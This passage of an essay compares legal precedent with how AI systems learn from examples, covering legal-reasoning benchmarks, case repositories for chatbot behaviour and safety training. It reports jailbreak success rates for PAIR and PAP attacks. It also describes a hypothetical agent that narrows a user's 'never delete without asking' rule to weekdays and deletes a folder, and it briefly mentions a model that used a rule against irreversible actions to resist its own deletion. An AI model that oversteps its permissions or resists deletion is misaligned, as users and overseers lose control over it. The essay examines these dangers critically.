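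In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied a different kind of explanation. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a much older and smaller model, to predict violations, then used two methods to extract the pieces of text behind its predictions. A legal expert read only the extracted pieces from ten cases. In seven cases, the pieces from one method neither supported a violation nor gave enough information to find one. The same was true of the other method's pieces in nine cases. Many pieces were fragments such as "stated that, based".

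The method that the expert judged less harshly had scored best on automatic measures of how much the extracted text affected LEGAL-BERT's confidence. A fragment can evidently affect a model without being a reason a lawyer would recognize. LEGAL-BERT may have relied on the wrong features, or the methods may have cut sensible passages into useless pieces. Either way, the result is weak evidence about late-2026 language models, which explain themselves in full sentences. Raina and colleagues' results are more relevant to those models and suggest that a readable explanation can still miss what decided the case.

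### Famous cases and missing answers

A model asked for the binding reason in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* could answer by repeating a textbook. Demir tested for such recall by giving models only a case's citation, without the surrounding passage. The strongest models still chose the right holding about three times in four, compared with one in five for guessing. But hiding names and citations in the full passages lowered scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points, so the models usually didn't need to recognize the case. They may still have seen the passages in training, since CaseHOLD draws on opinions from before 2021.

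Raina and colleagues used judgments published from April 2025 onward because they had found that models memorize well-known cases. Even so, about half of those judgments could have been in GPT-5.4's training data, which runs to August 2025. Fan and colleagues think familiarity with Chinese statutes helped models find the rules derived from those statutes. Invented cases, like those in the trade-secret test, largely avoid this problem.

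Real cases also lack an agreed answer. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a ratio is an abstract idea rather than a piece of text, so test designers have to use a substitute. CaseHOLD uses a later court's description of the case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) uses a sentence from a legal brief, at or just before the citation, although the lawyer who wrote it was arguing for a client. *TriBench-Ko* relies on agreement among lawyers and drops questions they couldn't agree on.

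Dropping those questions makes the scoring fairer but removes the hardest precedents. For example, a model that read *Whiston* as applying only to prisoners on discretionary release would agree with Lady Hale and disagree with the Court of Appeal in *Youngsam*. Marking its answer right or wrong would hide a dispute between senior judges.

A tester could instead ask the model to state the ratio of an invented judgment and then decide several new cases where the possible readings lead to different outcomes. For a judgment like *Whiston*, one new case would involve a prisoner released as of right. The tester could accept either reading where lawyers reasonably disagree, but would mark the model down if its decisions didn't follow from the ratio it had stated. The tester could also reverse the recorded outcomes of irrelevant past cases and check that the model's decisions stayed the same.

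## Where a learner's position differs from a later court's

Even a model that passed such a test might be wrong to treat its training examples as precedents. A judge has a duty to follow earlier cases, and a higher court can reverse her if she misreads them. A driving model may not have the same relationship to the driver it copies, and if it doesn't, some of the legal methods would need changing.

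### The case for the comparison

Horty thinks that reasoning from precedent is an ordinary skill that people use without legal training. He illustrates this with Jack and Jo's household and with the use of vague words. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) discusses an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but people could argue about bicycles, baby strollers or an ambulance answering an emergency call. Once someone with the power to decide has let bicycles in, it is harder to keep scooters out.

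These examples are illustrations, not evidence of how people usually think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people normally feel free to reverse an earlier decision if they have changed their minds. A company that orders stationery from one supplier in January hasn't committed itself to ordering there again. Jack and Jo are an exception because they agreed to treat each other's decisions as precedents. Horty is probably right that people don't need to be lawyers to reason this way, but they do seem to need some commitment like Jack and Jo's, and a driver who records her journeys hasn't made one.

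Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that judges and language models both respond to new situations by drawing on past ones, and that both need further guidance when the past supports several responses. In law, the holding of a case supplies a rule, and the facts supply an example of its use. For instance, the US Supreme Court's *Gertz* decision set a separate rule for defamation of private individuals, and its description of the plaintiff, Gertz, helps later courts decide who counts as a private individual. Caputo treats a model's training data as its precedents, the fine-tuning examples as the precedents most relevant to the case, and the output as "a kind of holding".

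A chatbot's answer is only weakly comparable to a court's holding. The holding becomes part of the law that later courts apply, but the chatbot's answer to one user usually has no effect on its answer to the next, unless the developer trains the model on it. Pretraining text is also a poor match for precedents because most of it doesn't record anyone's considered decision. Fine-tuning examples are the closest match.

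In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed building a set of precedents for AI systems. They started with 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI system, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should be. In six workshops, twenty legal experts considered five kinds of response, such as refusing, giving general information or asking a follow-up question. They also discussed which facts affected their choice, such as whether children play the game.

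The researchers then had GPT-4 write versions of the question that changed one of these facts. In one version, the game's advertisers collect no data. In another they collect data for themselves, and in a third they share the data with the company. Members of the public would rate the responses to each version, and an AI system would use the rated cases as precedents. If people approved of a direct answer to one version but not to the next, the system could tell that the changed fact mattered.

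This is a sensible way to combine changing one feature at a time with asking people for reasons. But the paper only describes the process and does not test whether the cases change what a model does. Caputo, who later began working with the team, notes that they had not yet used the method to train a language model.

The closest experiment is by Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They generated answers to 500 harmful requests, with written reasoning based either on detailed safety rules or on a simple instruction and some illustrative cases. They then trained two small models on the requests, reasoning and answers. The table shows how often two standard attacks, PAIR and PAP, got each model to comply with harmful requests.

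| Training | Llama-3-8B, PAIR | Llama-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no extra training | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| refusals without reasoning | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| reasoning from a simple instruction and cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

The cases did better than the detailed rules in every column, and models trained with them were also more helpful with harmless requests. Training on bare refusals stopped more attacks in three of the four columns, but also made the models refuse many harmless requests.

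The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cases, because the version with cases also had much simpler rules. Testing those simpler rules without the cases would have helped separate the two effects. Cases also didn't help in every setup. When Jin and colleagues put the instructions in the prompt instead of training on them, the PAIR attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B 72% of the time with the cases, 78% with the detailed rules, and 44% with neither.

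### Following a decision that was wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority if there are good reasons to believe it is correct, for instance because able judges heard thorough arguments. It has practical authority if it helps make the law what it is. If a later judge is sure that the earlier court made a mistake, she has little reason to follow a decision with only theoretical authority, but one with practical authority still binds her.

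A driver's demonstration usually has only theoretical authority, which means it is evidence, and sometimes bad evidence, of how she wants the car to behave. Suppose she drives through a red light because she is looking at her phone. If the car treated this as a precedent under the reason model, it would conclude that something in the scene outweighed the red light, and it might run other red lights for the same supposed reason. The car ought to be able to treat the demonstration as a mistake.

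A learner can do this by weighing demonstrations against each other. Suppose the driver does the opposite of what she wants 10% of the time, at random, and the car starts with no idea whether she wants it to stop in a particular situation. After one recording of her stopping, the odds are 9 to 1 that she does. If she then drives on twice in the same situation, the odds become

$$9 \times \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{9} = \frac{1}{9},$$

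or 9 to 1 against. A lower court can't outvote a binding precedent like this. The calculation would mislead the car if her mistakes weren't random, for example if she always checks her phone at the same junction.

Some legal systems come closer to this than England's. In France, court decisions officially apply the law without making it, although lawyers rely on them heavily in practice. Caputo mentions a related doctrine, *jurisprudence constante*, which gives past decisions something like binding force only after a long series of similar ones. This doctrine suits demonstrations better, because one careless moment would carry little weight. An engineer could still use the lawyers' methods for working out which reasons a decision depended on, but she should drop the requirement that the learner stay consistent with every past decision.

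Some demonstrations do settle a question, though. The encyclopedia entry discusses people who innocently buy stolen goods. Some legal systems let the buyer keep them and others don't, and arguably neither answer is wrong. Once a court has chosen one, fairness gives later courts a reason to choose the same. Similarly, if someone shows a household robot that the mugs go in the left cupboard, their choice makes that cupboard correct, and the robot should keep using it even if the one on the right is slightly closer to the sink.

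A model spec can also have something like practical authority, since a developer may want the model to follow a rule even when the model's own reasoning supports doing otherwise. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that law has a better claim to guide AI than a company's own policies do. Democratic laws ideally come from a publicly accountable process, whereas companies often write their specs with little public input. Kolt and colleagues would therefore make the law a minimum standard for AI behavior. Their argument is a good reason to question who writes a spec, but it doesn't follow that the model should choose which parts to obey.

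### Reasons that an opponent has tested

Before a judge publishes her reasons, she usually hears each side attack the other's arguments. In *Carney*, the justices' questions made one lawyer narrow his rule twice. Even a judge who decides first and finds her reasons afterward has heard the objections to them. A driver who explains herself to an engineer rarely faces an opponent, so she might not think of plastic bags when she says that she stops for anything in the road.

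Most demonstrations come without reasons, so Abramowicz and Stearns's definition of a holding can't be applied to them, and only the defaults in Goodhart's theory can. The test of changing one feature to see whether the driver still brakes works as before, because it requires only her actions.

The workshops held by Feng and colleagues partly replace legal argument, because the experts explained which facts mattered to them and heard comments from the others. The public's ratings, however, are just numbers from 1 to 5. Caputo suggests letting people write down their reasons as well, but he also values what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a case without agreeing on why. For example, two people could guide a chatbot to be more careful with questions about a children's game even if one is worried about privacy and the other about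 children spending too much money on extras.

But the difference will matter when someone asks about a children's game that collects no data and sells expensive extras. Lady Hale and the majority agreed that Whiston should lose, yet their reasons led to opposite answers for Youngsam. Caputo could reply that the public can judge the new case too and so add another precedent. That seems reasonable if someone notices the problem before the chatbot has to answer. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* also notes that a language model asked to invent cases may mostly produce typical ones. It could then miss the cases that would reveal the disagreement.

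### Who may narrow a rule, and who corrects the mistakes

Even the lowest court may distinguish a precedent, but a higher court can reverse it on appeal if the distinction is bad. Congress can also pass a law to overturn a court decision, and Caputo observes that in doing so it tells courts how to decide such cases in the future.

These checks matter because Raz's two conditions for narrowing a rule are easy to meet. Suppose a user tells an AI agent never to delete files without asking, and every time it has asked was on a weekday. On Saturday it adds "on weekdays" to the rule and deletes a folder. The new rule is narrower and fits everything the agent did before, so it meets both conditions. If a judge drew this distinction, the losing side could appeal and a higher court would ask what difference Saturday made, but the agent's user may not learn of it until she needs the folder.

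The model that used a rule against irreversible actions to resist its own deletion showed that the danger is real. Still, an agent that is not allowed to distinguish between cases would apply instructions in situations their author never imagined. One compromise is to let the agent narrow a permission by itself but require it to ask before narrowing a prohibition. For example, if the user allows it to delete temporary files, it can decide to keep one that looks important. This works only when the agent can safely do nothing, which a self-driving car in traffic often can't.

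An agent also needs a different standard from a court's for deciding when to distinguish. Because it is supposed to do what its user wants, it should narrow a rule only as she would have. It should ask whether she would have made an exception for Saturdays, and she obviously wouldn't have. Some theorists have suggested a similar limit for courts, that a court may narrow a rule only as the earlier court would have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects this as an account of legal practice, because courts often draw distinctions without asking what the earlier court would have thought. Aristotle gave advice closer to the agent's standard. When a general law produces a wrong result in an unforeseen case, he advised saying what the lawmaker would have said if present.

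Developers correct models too, by testing them, collecting complaints and retraining them. This is in some ways a stronger check than an appeal, because retraining can change a model's behavior in every later conversation. But someone who loses a lawsuit can read the judgment and often has a right to challenge it, while a user may never see the narrower rule that a model applied. Caputo wants the public to deliberate about how models draw analogies as well as about the results, which might expose some of these rules before they do harm.

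### Readings that no judge would consider

A competent lawyer wouldn't argue that *Donoghue* applies only to ginger beer bought in August. The encyclopedia entry attributes some of the agreement among judges to legal education, their working environment and how legal systems select them. Judges also know that later courts can distinguish or overrule their decisions, which encourages them to rely on values their colleagues share. Linna and Linna similarly describe comparing cases as a judgment shaped by a society's values rather than a count of matching facts.

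A robot that learns only from demonstrations lacks the assumptions that lawyers share. For the robot taking a book from a shelf, a white background was as good a reason to pull horizontally as the absence of a book on top. Language models have an advantage because they learn from a huge amount of human writing and probably pick up many of these assumptions. Caputo cites an Anthropic study in which a model trained on roughly one principle, to do what is good for humanity, detected harmfulness better than a model trained on human feedback. It could hardly have done that without some shared sense of what is good.

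The Anthropic researchers warned, however, that a model's understanding of such a principle will be tied to a particular culture and depend in complex ways on its pretraining data. Language models also still make some comparisons a lawyer wouldn't defend. For example, irrelevant denials affected DeepSeek's refund decisions.

An engineer therefore has to state more than a judge does. Goodhart could state only a few defaults about time, place and identity because his readers already knew what else to ignore. The experts' lists in the case repository serve a similar purpose for a model, but testing everything on them takes many cases. If each of the 33 questions had five important facts, with three versions of each fact, varying one fact at a time would take 15 versions of each question, or 495 in total. Trying every combination would take $3^5 = 243$ versions of each, or 8,019 in total.

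Caputo objects that the lists reflect the views of a small group. He would prefer to have a language model generate varied cases without expert guidance and let the public's judgments determine which similarities matter. This could reveal a fact the experts had overlooked. But people would then see only the variations the model generated, and if it never varied the children's ages, nobody would get the chance to say that age mattered.
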